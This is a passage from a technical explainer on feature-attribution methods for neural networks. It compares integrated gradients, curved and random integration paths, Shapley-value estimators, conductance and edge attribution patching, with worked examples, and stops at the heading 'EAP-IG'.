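The other theorems drop that restriction but need stronger axioms. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when *F* depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for investors who put money into a common fund than for machine learning. Under symmetric monotonicity, if *F* never rises faster in feature *i* than *G* does in feature *j*, then *i*'s score per unit of change must not exceed *j*'s. Unchanged features must score 0.

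Under the rule for products of powers, IG with a zero baseline divides *x*₁² × *x*₂ in proportion to the exponents, giving ⅔ to *x*₁ and ⅓ to *x*₂, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Now suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are gates on two attention heads. When each gate is either 0 or 1, *x*₁² × *x*₂ and *x*₁ × *x*₂ are always equal, so no experiment that switches heads fully on or off could distinguish them. IG scores them differently because it also depends on how they behave when the gates are partly open. This is an advantage only if one cares about that behavior, and no axiom determines whether one should.

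### Rotating a hidden layer

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that used IG to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, defends the straight line in another way in its post *Interpretability*. A hidden layer has no privileged basis, meaning that one can rotate the axes used to describe its activation vector and adjust the weights on either side without changing what the network computes. Apollo Research therefore adds an axiom about rotations. If the axes are rotated so that the activation, measured from the baseline, lies entirely along the first one, that coordinate should get the whole score and the others, which are all zero, should get nothing.

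The proof sketch uses a test function which, in the rotated axes, is

*y*₁ × exp(−*z*(*y*₂² + *y*₃² + …)), with *z* > 0.

The activation lies at *y*₁ = *L*, with all other coordinates zero, so the scores must sum to *L*. On any curve, the score of *y*₁ is the integral of the exponential as *y*₁ goes from 0 to *L*. The exponential is 1 on the first axis and smaller everywhere else. If the curve is monotone in the original axes, *y*₁ never decreases along it, so any departure from the first axis brings the score of *y*₁ below *L*. The other coordinates must get the remainder, which is never negative, so averaging over several curves can't cancel it.

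The calculation is correct. When the activation is (1, 1), *z* = 1, and the curve changes the first entry before the second, the perpendicular direction gets about 0.20 of a total of 1.41.

But it assumes that the curve stays the same when the axes rotate. A rule such as "change the first coordinate, then the second" doesn't keep the same curve. When the rule is reapplied in the rotated axes, it changes only *y*₁, because *y*₂ is zero at both ends. The result is the straight line, which satisfies the axiom. Every monotone path method satisfies the axiom under this reading. To exclude paths other than the straight line, one has to require explicitly that the curve doesn't depend on the axes, which is much closer to assuming the conclusion. The sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem without non-decreasing positivity, so it has the same gap as the 2017 argument.

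Even with both repairs, the scores depend on the choice of axes, because each score is the share assigned to one coordinate. In the replies to the post, one of its defenders notes that for a single input, the direction that mattered is trivially the direction of the activation itself. Their project therefore looked for directions that the network reuses across many inputs.

The argument fits the residual stream well. It fits the neurons of an MLP block less well, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes different from other directions. It hardly applies to gates on whole heads, because a rotated coordinate that mixes the gates of different heads doesn't correspond to anything a researcher would want to switch off.

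### Whether scores need to add up

One commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected the programme's starting assumptions. They saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, and didn't think completeness was worth requiring. They thought there was no sensible way to get it, in neural networks or in attribution generally. Apollo tentatively replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that scores without some bound can hardly be called attributions. They also pointed out that the post's title calls IG only "a decent attribution method".

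The leave-one-out effect, with its sign reversed so that helpful components score positively, satisfies sensitivity, dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. Of the six axioms, it fails only completeness. Without completeness, the axioms give no reason to prefer IG to plain ablation, and the only remaining reason is the difference in compute.

Suppose that two heads are both needed for an answer worth 1 logit. Ablating either one loses the whole logit, so the effects sum to 2. If either head is enough by itself, ablating one loses nothing, so the effects sum to 0. A complete and symmetric method gives each head ½ in both cases. These scores divide the total fairly, but they don't match the effect of ablating either head, and they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

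So the commenter seems right that a score can be informative about interventions without completeness. The normalisation argument is also weaker than it looks, because one can divide any set of scores by a common number. Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it takes the root mean square of each score over a dataset. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the averages no longer add up to the output. Completeness is still useful for dividing a total, though Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

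### Integration paths that adapt

Other researchers deliberately use curved paths. On images, IG tends to scatter scores over irrelevant background pixels. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, attribute part of this noise to the straight path. They found that the full gradient along this path is often far larger than the slope in the direction of travel, so most of the gradient reflects changes that have little to do with the output's rise from baseline to input. These irrelevant parts of the gradient point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they add up instead of cancelling.

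Guided IG chooses its curve as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards the input, and repeat.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores identified regions marked by human annotators, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the Inception network on ImageNet photographs, the measure rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with the curved path. On retina scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, and reached 0.863 only when they forced the curve back to the straight line at 20 anchor points. A method does well on this test if it gives high scores to the marked regions, whether or not the network used them to make its prediction.

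The curve now depends on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave open whether linearity still holds, but a small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and always moves the feature with the smaller gradient. For *x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₁, *x*₂ moves first and the scores are (3, 0). For *x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₂, *x*₁ moves first and the scores are (0, 3). The added terms alone score (2, 0) and (0, 2), so linearity would require *x*₁*x*₂ to score both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Guided IG scores for a logit difference therefore needn't equal the difference between the scores for the two logits.

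Guided IG also fails affine scale invariance, because changing a feature's units can change which gradient is smallest. This is harmless for pixels, which share a scale, but less so for activations with different scales. The method satisfies completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry. The appendix to *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves symmetry by showing that interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so they move together along the path.

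Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the opposite trade in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline into simple patterns, then add the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. The path depends on the input and baseline but not on the model, so the method satisfies linearity. Kim and colleagues say that it preserves "IG's full axiomatic guarantees", but their symmetry proof covers rearrangements of the image such as rotations and reflections, not swaps of two arbitrary pixels.

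Bringing in the patterns strictly one after the other can violate the original axiom even on an image of four pixels. Suppose three pixels are white (1), the bottom right one is black (0), and the baseline is black. The first pattern takes the top left pixel to 1.17 and the top right one to 0.72, and the second brings both to 1. If *F* is the product of these two pixels, they score 0.28 and 0.72, although they are interchangeable and have equal values. The black pixel rises to 0.45 and falls back to 0, so the path also isn't monotone and violates non-decreasing positivity.

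On images, changing the path raises scores substantially, but a straight line with a better baseline gives most of the same improvement. Kim and colleagues add pixels in order of their attribution scores, delete them in the same order, and take the difference between the model's average confidence in the two runs. For a ResNet18 network on ImageNet, this difference was 0.159 for IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.342 for Spectral IG. In a separate test on the same dataset and network, replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image raised plain IG from 0.156 to 0.304.

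The case for a curved path is even weaker for language models. In a pilot study on text classification, Kim and colleagues found that Spectral IG came close to IG only when they set it to bring in all the patterns almost at once, which makes the path nearly straight. However, EAP-GP does use an adaptive integration path to score connections in transformers.

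## Averaging over orders of change: Shapley values and sampling

An attribution method can average over many integration paths instead of choosing one. The best-known such average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a neural network, the calculation starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to their input values one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

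With *n* features there are *n*! orders, but the change a feature causes depends only on which features are already on. Write *v*(*S*) for the output when the features in a set *S* have their input values and all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then the sum, over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, of

[|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

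where |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and null player. Efficiency is another name for completeness, and null player is the counterpart of dummy. The theorem covers only methods that depend solely on the values *v*(*S*), so it doesn't rule out IG, which also uses the outputs at inputs where the features are partly switched on.

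### Edges and diagonals

The possible settings of three gates, each between 0 and 1, form a cube whose eight corners are the possible sets of open gates. Opening the gates one at a time follows a path along three edges from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and there are six such paths, one for each order. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes the Shapley value as the average of the path methods along all these paths, while IG, which the paper calls the Aumann-Shapley method, follows the cube's diagonal. Integrating the gradient along an edge gives the difference in output between its two corners, so the Shapley value can be computed without gradients.

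We can also move gradually from Shapley values to IG by dividing the cube into a grid of smaller cubes and walking from corner to corner along their edges, choosing each direction at random. As the grid becomes finer, the walks concentrate around the diagonal, and their average score approaches IG for reasonably regular functions.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, *x*₁ is the smaller of the two, so the slope is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, and IG gives *x*₁ the whole change of 1. The Shapley value instead averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. Switching on the first leaves the minimum at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 1. The second feature gets the whole change in each order, so each feature averages ½. They call it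 "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. IG identifies the feature that limits the output, while the Shapley value reflects that the output rises only when both features are switched on.

The methods can also disagree less drastically. Take *f* = ReLU(2*z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1), where both gates go from 0 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 2. With both gates at *α*, the ReLU is on once 3*α* exceeds 1, so it is on for the last two thirds of the line. The slopes there are 2 for *z*₁ and 1 for *z*₂, and IG gives 4/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values come from two orders:

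| Order | Change from *z*₁ | Change from *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ first | 1 | 1 |
| *z*₂ first | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The disagreement is entirely about the interaction, the part of the change that belongs to neither gate alone. Opening only *z*₁ adds 1, opening only *z*₂ adds 0, and opening both adds 2, so the interaction is 1, which the Shapley value splits equally between the gates.

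IG splits the interaction according to where in the square it occurs. In their proof, Sun and Sundararajan compare the two methods by integrating the mixed derivative, the rate at which one gate's slope changes as the other gate opens. With *z*₁ on the horizontal axis, IG gives *z*₁ the part of this integral below the diagonal and *z*₂ the part above it. In the ReLU example, the slopes change only where the ReLU switches on, along a line from (0, 1) to (½, 0). One third of the interaction lies below the diagonal and two thirds above, so the scores are 1 + 1/3 and 0 + 2/3. In the minimum example, the slopes change only where *x*₁ = *x*₂, which is entirely below the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so *x*₁ gets the whole interaction.

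### Owen's theorem

In 1972 Guillermo Owen found a way to write the Shapley value as an integral along the diagonal too. The integral uses a different function, the multilinear extension of *v*. Suppose that each feature *i* is on with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, and write *E*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) for the expected output. In the notation of Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, slightly adapted, the theorem is

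Shapley value of *i* = ∫₀¹ [∂*E*/∂*p*ᵢ at the point (*t*, …, *t*)] d*t*.

A short argument shows why this works:

1. Give each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and switch it on when it arrives. All orders are then equally likely.
2. If feature *i* arrives at time *t*, each other feature has already arrived with probability *t*.
3. *E* is linear in *p*ᵢ, so its slope is the expected output with *i* on minus the expected output with *i* off. At (*t*, …, *t*) this is the expected change when *i* arrives at time *t*.
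4. Averaging over all arrival times gives the average over all orders.

In the ReLU example, the output is 2 with both inputs on, 1 with only *z*₁ on, and 0 otherwise. This gives *E* = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂. Along the diagonal *p*₁ = *p*₂ = *t*, the slopes with respect to *p*₁ and *p*₂ are 1 + *t* and *t*, which integrate to 3/2 and 1/2, as before.

IG sets both gates to *t* and runs the function on that fractional input. In Owen's integral, each gate is fully open with probability *t* and fully closed otherwise.

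| *t* | Output with both gates at *t* | Expected output with each gate open with probability *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU is off when both gates are a quarter open. If each gate is instead fully open a quarter of the time, the ReLU is on whenever *z*₁ is open.

The two columns would be equal for a multilinear function, a sum of terms that each multiply distinct features, such as 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃. For independent switches, the expected value of a product is the product of the probabilities, so running the function at *t* gives the same result as averaging over random switches. Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and Shapley values agree for every pair of baseline and input exactly when the function is a multilinear function plus functions of single features. For other functions, the two methods can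 still agree on a particular pair. For example, both give ½ to each gate in ReLU(*z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1) because the function is symmetric.

A transformer with only attention heads, frozen attention patterns and no normalization is multilinear in gates on its heads. Its output is a sum over routes, and each route passes through a head at most once, so no gate is multiplied by itself. In a full transformer, the MLP blocks, the normalization and the attention patterns all break this property. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) nevertheless uses IG to approximate Shapley values with little computation when there are too many features to calculate them directly. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the function.

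Owen's formula also relates Shapley values to ablation. At *t* = 1, every other component is on, and the slope is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. At *t* = 0, the slope is the effect of switching on one component with all the others ablated. Liu, Parilina and Zhao add that the slope at *t* = ½ is the Banzhaf value, which averages a component's effect over all sets with equal weight.

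They also show that the Shapley value gives the same total weight, 1/*n*, to each possible number of other features that are on. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the leave-one-out effect would have a weight of 1/144. Half the total weight would go to networks with at least half of the other heads ablated, and these may behave very differently from the original model.

### What one can sample

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of features. For 14 inputs to a simple climate model, *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) needed 16,384 runs. For 144 attention heads, the number would be about 2 × 10⁴³. Estimates therefore rely on random samples, but methods with similar names sample different things and so estimate different quantities.

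| Drawn at random | What the average estimates | Work per draw |
|---|---|---|
| A point on one line | IG | One gradient |
| A baseline and a point on its line | IG averaged over baselines | One gradient |
| A whole integration path | An average of path methods | One gradient per step |
| An order of the features | Shapley value | About *n* forward passes |
| A set of features that are on | Shapley value | About *n* + 1 forward passes |

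A gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes. With independent draws, the random error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many.

### Points on one line

The simplest estimator of IG draws *m* random values of *α*, averages the gradients there and multiplies by the distance from the baseline. It is unbiased but usually a poor choice for a single line. In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) from 0 to 2, each draw gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the typical error with 100 draws is 0.1. With 100 evenly spaced steps, the error was 0.02.

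Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input, and average the resulting IG scores. A gradient at position *α* counts only if the sampled baseline comes before it. If the baselines are spread uniformly, this happens with probability *α*, so the average equals

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ *α* × [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*.

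An ordinary Riemann sum can approximate this integral, so no sampling is necessary. For smooth functions, its error shrinks as 1/*m*, compared with 1/√*m* for random baselines. The scores now sum to *F*(*x*) minus the average output along the line, instead of *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Kamalov and colleagues present the method as a noise filter. If the gradients along the line contain independent random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of its value under IG. They confirm this on three small functions, where the variance fell from about 0.0099 to 0.0033. But for a linear function the score itself halves, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its value under IG, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score. Multiplying every IG score by 0.58 would reduce the variance just as much.

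The weighting helps if a function rises mainly near the input, because the score then shrinks less than the noise. But in the saturation example, the function rises only in the first half of the line, where the weights are smallest, so the score drops from the correct 1 to 0.25. The weighting thus brings back part of the saturation problem that IG solves.

### Baselines

Averaging IG over many baselines avoids relying on a single one, but with *k* baselines and *m* steps it takes *k* × *m* gradients. Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced, needs fewer. For each draw:

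1. Pick a baseline *x*′ at random from a dataset.
2. Pick *α* at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′) and multiply it, feature by feature, by *x* − *x*′.

The average over draws converges to the average of IG over baselines from the dataset. A hundred gradients can cover a hundred different baselines, instead of a hundred points on the line from a single baseline. Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised a model for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One draw per training step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. They used 100 draws when picturing the attributions for single images.

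On synthetic data, Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmark measures, usually by about 2%. Erion and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.00007 for this result, but their test assumes the measures are independent. The measures all come from the same kind of data and many are variants of each other, so the *p*-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

The scores sum to *F*(*x*) minus the average output over the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on financial forecasts, points out that Expected Gradients with a broad set of baselines therefore explains how one run differs from an average reference, not why two particular runs differ. The same applies to comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) also objects that the method counts every baseline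 equally, however irrelevant it is to the input. It gives the baselines different weights for each input.

Averaging IG over baselines doesn't turn it into the Shapley value, because each path is still a diagonal, which changes all the features together, while the Shapley value uses paths along edges, which change one feature at a time. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines one Shapley value for a single baseline and another that averages over random baselines, so the choice between edges and diagonals is separate from the choice of baseline.

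### Whole integration paths

In *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, Jeon, Jeong and Choi keep the baseline fixed and draw the curve at random. For each feature, they break a separate stick of length 1 into random pieces and assign each piece a random time. At that time, the feature moves from its baseline value toward its input value by a fraction of the total distance equal to the piece's length. No feature ever reverses, and the final score is the average over many such curves.

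A setting called the concentration controls the size of the pieces. When it is high, each feature moves in many tiny steps, and the curve approaches the straight line of IG. When it is close to zero, almost the whole stick is one piece, so each feature makes a single jump at a random time, as in the argument for Owen's theorem. The average is then the Shapley value if the integral along each jump is exact, so the method covers a range from Shapley values to IG.

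Jeon and colleagues tested it on images in two ways. In one test they added the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image first, and higher model confidence meant a better result. In the other they deleted those pixels first, and lower confidence was better.

| Network | Adding: IG | Adding: random curves | Deleting: IG | Deleting: random curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.443 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
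| Inception-v3 | 0.243 | 0.704 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.515 | 0.038 | 0.018 |

The gains on the adding test are very large, but they may come more from smoothness than from integration. FullGrad, a gradient method that uses no integration path, scored 0.415 for VGG-16 on this test, nearly as high as the random curves. On the deleting test it scored 0.110, far worse than IG. The random curves did best on both tests, so smoothness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At low concentrations, the random curves also produced checkered patterns in the background. Each curve takes as much computation as a full IG calculation.

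In *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) integrate over the attention scores of a language model's last layer instead of the word embeddings. Despite the method's name, they randomize the baseline, which is a copy of the attention scores with a random amount of noise added. They draw 24 baselines and take 30 steps from each, for 720 gradients in total.

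Barkan and colleagues keep whichever of the 24 results does best on the metric used to evaluate explanations, instead of averaging them, and may choose a different one for another metric. This makes the method a search rather than an estimate of a fixed quantity, and drawing more baselines can only improve the result on the chosen metric. They report better results than every competing method for BERT-type models on all datasets and metrics, but part of this advantage may come from picking the best of 24 attempts. The scores also lack completeness, because the integral multiplies each gradient by the attention score at that point.

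### Orders

To estimate Shapley values directly, one draws *M* random orders and averages each feature's changes. Neighbouring steps share a run, so an order needs only *n* + 1 runs, and the runs with everything off and everything on are the same for all orders. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray, gives a sufficient number of orders:

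*M* ≥ (*r*² / 2*ε*²) × ln(2*n* / *δ*).

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every estimate is then within *ε* of the true value. Here *r* is the width of the range that contains all the changes a feature can cause. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* warns that *r* can be twice the width of the output's range, because a feature can raise or lower the output.

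For example, suppose switching on any of 144 heads changes a logit difference by between −0.5 and 0.5, so *r* = 1. Estimating every head's value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 433 orders, or about 62,000 forward passes. IG with 300 steps takes the equivalent of about 900 forward passes, whatever the number of heads, though it estimates a different quantity. The bound assumes the worst case, so fewer orders may be enough.

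The number of orders needed grows only with log *n*, but this guarantee covers each score separately. The theorem in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) limits the length of the whole vector of errors, but it requires a number of orders proportional to *n* log *n*. Even a single order takes many runs when the input is large, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000. They also suspect that some mixtures of input and baseline distort the scores because they are so unlike the training data.

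A common improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. Each order credits an interaction between two features entirely to the one that comes later, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the credit equally. If the function has no interactions among three or more features, a single order and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values, as *Shapley Values* (2025) proves.

With larger interactions, reversal can be useless. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three heads are on, and 0 otherwise. Whichever head comes second causes the whole change, and it is still second in the reversed order, so the reversed run gives the same result. A different random order would have been more informative. In general, reversal helps only if a feature's changes in an order and its reverse are negatively correlated.

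In *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, Mitchell (2021) instead chooses orders spread evenly over all the possibilities. In the paper's experiments, this gave smaller errors than existing methods for the same number of model runs.

### Subsets

Okhrati and Lipani turned Owen's integral into a sampling method. They step *t* from 0 to 1 in equal increments. At each value, they draw a few random sets, turning each feature on with probability *t*, and measure how much each feature changes the output. A variant pairs every set with its complement. In their tests on small neural networks, random sets gave more accurate estimates than the same number of random orders.

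In *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) point out that the method is biased. A fixed grid of *t* values is enough to cause bias. If an output of 1 needs three heads, the expected change from any one of them is *t*², which integrates to 1/3. An equal average over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives 0.35, and drawing more sets at each value doesn't remove the error. *DU-Shapley* (2023) states Owen's theorem with *t* as a random number, which suggests fixing this by drawing a new *t* for every set.

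KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, runs the model on random sets of features, fits a linear function to the outputs, and uses the function's coefficients as the estimated scores. Each run informs the estimates for all the features, not only the one being switched. According to the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), the fit has a small bias but much lower variance than an unbiased version, and sampling each set together with its complement speeds up convergence about tenfold. Researchers also ablate random sets of components in transformers, though not always to estimate Shapley values.

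A more accurate estimate of the Shapley value isn't necessarily a better guide to what happens when features are removed. Liu, Parilina and Zhao depart from the Shapley weights to emphasise the smallest and largest sets of features, which are few enough to run exhaustively. They removed features in order of importance, retrained the model after each removal, and scored each ranking by how quickly performance fell. On a concrete-strength dataset with 15 features, their ranking scored 0.5319 for one model, against 0.5320 for exact Shapley values, and took 15 seconds instead of 11.5 minutes. On an income dataset it scored 0.0732, against 0.0700 for the exact values. They could calculate exact Shapley values for four combinations of dataset and model, and the exact ranking was the best in only one.

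## Scoring components inside the network

An attention head is harder to score than a pixel, because its output depends on earlier layers and affects later ones. Applying IG to a head requires choosing what to move from its baseline to its actual value, and how to treat the other components during that change. Methods with similar names make these choices differently, and only some of their scores match the effect of an intervention.

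### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the integration path in input space and calculate how much of the attribution flows through each hidden neuron, which they call the neuron's conductance. Here *y*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* in some layer.

1. If every route from input to output passes through the layer, the chain rule splits the slope for input *i* into one term per neuron: ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ (∂*F*/∂*y*ⱼ) × (∂*y*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ).
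2. Keeping only neuron *j*'s term in the IG formula and adding up over the inputs gives its conductance: Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*ⱼ) × (∂*y*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) d*α*.
3. Adding up over all neurons in the layer restores the IG scores of the inputs, which sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Conductance is therefore complete within a layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the heads of any one layer, so the layer must include the stream for completeness to hold. Adding conductances across layers isn't useful, since each layer's conductances already sum to the whole change.

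The formula becomes simpler if one notices that Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (∂*y*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) is the speed at which *y*ⱼ changes as *α* rises. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, use this to write

conductance of neuron *j* = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*ⱼ) × (d*y*ⱼ/d*α*) d*α*.

This is a path method on the hidden layer. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier layers as turning the path through input space into a curve through hidden space. One can compute the integral by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, then summing the products. This needs only ordinary gradients, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add special operators to their software.

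For example, let *x* go from 0 to 1, with *y*₁ = *x*, *y*₂ = *x*² and an output of *y*₁ × *y*₂. The activations follow the bent curve from Lerma and Lucas's example, so the conductances are ⅓ and ⅔. A straight line between the same hidden endpoints would give ½ to each. If *y*₂ is instead *x*(1 − *x*), it is 0 at both ends, so resetting it to its baseline value does not change the output. But its conductance is −1/6, because it rises and then falls along the path.

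### Internal influence

A few months earlier, *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a simpler measure, internal influence. It is the average of ∂*F*/∂*y*ⱼ over a chosen distribution of inputs, such as a single image, all images of one class, or the points between a baseline and an input. In the last case, internal influence uses the same gradients as conductance but doesn't multiply them by the change in activation.

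Conductance and internal influence can then have opposite signs. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a neuron computes *y* = −*x* and the output is *y*. When *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The conductance is −1, while the internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the positive sign incorrect. It is incorrect for the neuron's share of the change in output, but it correctly indicates that raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. Unlike conductance, internal influence also depends on the units used to measure a neuron's activation.

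Leino and colleagues used influence to extract single-class classifiers from VGG16, an image network. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, they kept those with the most positive and most negative influence on a class and zeroed the rest. The chainsaw classifier kept less than a quarter of the neurons, yet the share of images recognised rose from 14% to 71%, with no false positives. They chose how many neurons to keep by searching for the best result, which may explain part of the gain.

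Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with ablation on 100 photographs. For each photograph, they ablated the top 10 filters one at a time. A filter is a group of neurons that detects one pattern anywhere in the image.

| Score | Correlation with the ablation effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

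They consider the first result an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. That is a strange complaint if one wants to know the leave-one-out effect. Conductance measures a different effect, because all the filters change together along its integration path. It also uses the activations on a black image as its baseline, while the ablation sets the filter's output to zero. Conductance still identified filters that mattered as a group. When filters were ablated in order of conductance, removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters was enough to change the prediction, whereas ablating the top 10 by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

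Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They ablated the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conductance had almost the same error as a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation (458 versus 457 in the first layer tested, 256 versus 255 in the second). Completeness guarantees agreement only when one ablates every neuron in the layer, so the guarantee did not apply to this test.

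### Attribution patching and its edge version

Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation by a single gradient instead of integrating. The gradient is taken in the run that would receive the patch. Nanda uses the corrupted run, while researchers who patch in the opposite direction use the clean one. The two versions can give a component quite different scores if the metric changes nonlinearly with the activation.

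The scores of all heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention block, because the estimate is linear. Scores from different layers can't be combined this way, since a head in layer 8 may only be passing on the output of a head in layer 7.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the estimate to edges and call the result Edge Attribution Patching (EAP). The input of a component *v* is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so changing one of these outputs, as seen by *v* alone, changes *v*'s input by the same amount. The EAP score of the edge from *u* to *v* is therefore

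(*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*

where

- *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* in the clean and corrupted runs
- *L* is a loss, usually the metric with its sign reversed
- ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, in the clean run.

After the one backward pass, scoring each edge takes only a multiplication and a sum. By the chain rule, the scores of all edges leaving *u* add up to the attribution-patching score of *u*. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

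EAP fails completely when the loss is KL divergence, a popular choice that measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. In an unpatched clean run the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, 0. The gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

### A saturated attention weight

A gradient can also be misleadingly small at a single component. Suppose that a head can attend to two tokens. The softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, gives the first token the weight

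*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the two attention scores. Let *d* be 0 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9975, a change of about 0.498.

The slope of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *d* = 0 but only 0.0025 at *d* = 6. Each estimate below multiplies a slope, or an average of slopes, by 6.

| Where the slope is taken | Estimated change |
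|---|---|
| Clean end, *d* = 6 | 0.015 |
| Corrupted end, *d* = 0 | 1.5 |
| Average of both ends | 0.757 |
| Five steps, slope at the end of each (1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6) | 0.349 |
| Five steps, slope at the middle of each (0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2, 5.4) | 0.498 |

The clean gradient misses 97% of the change because the softmax is nearly flat by the time *d* reaches 6. The gradient at the other end gives three times the correct answer. When there are few steps, it matters where the slope is taken. With five steps, taking it at the midpoint of each recovers the change to three decimal places, while taking it at the end of each gives an estimate that is 30% too low.

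### EAP-IG

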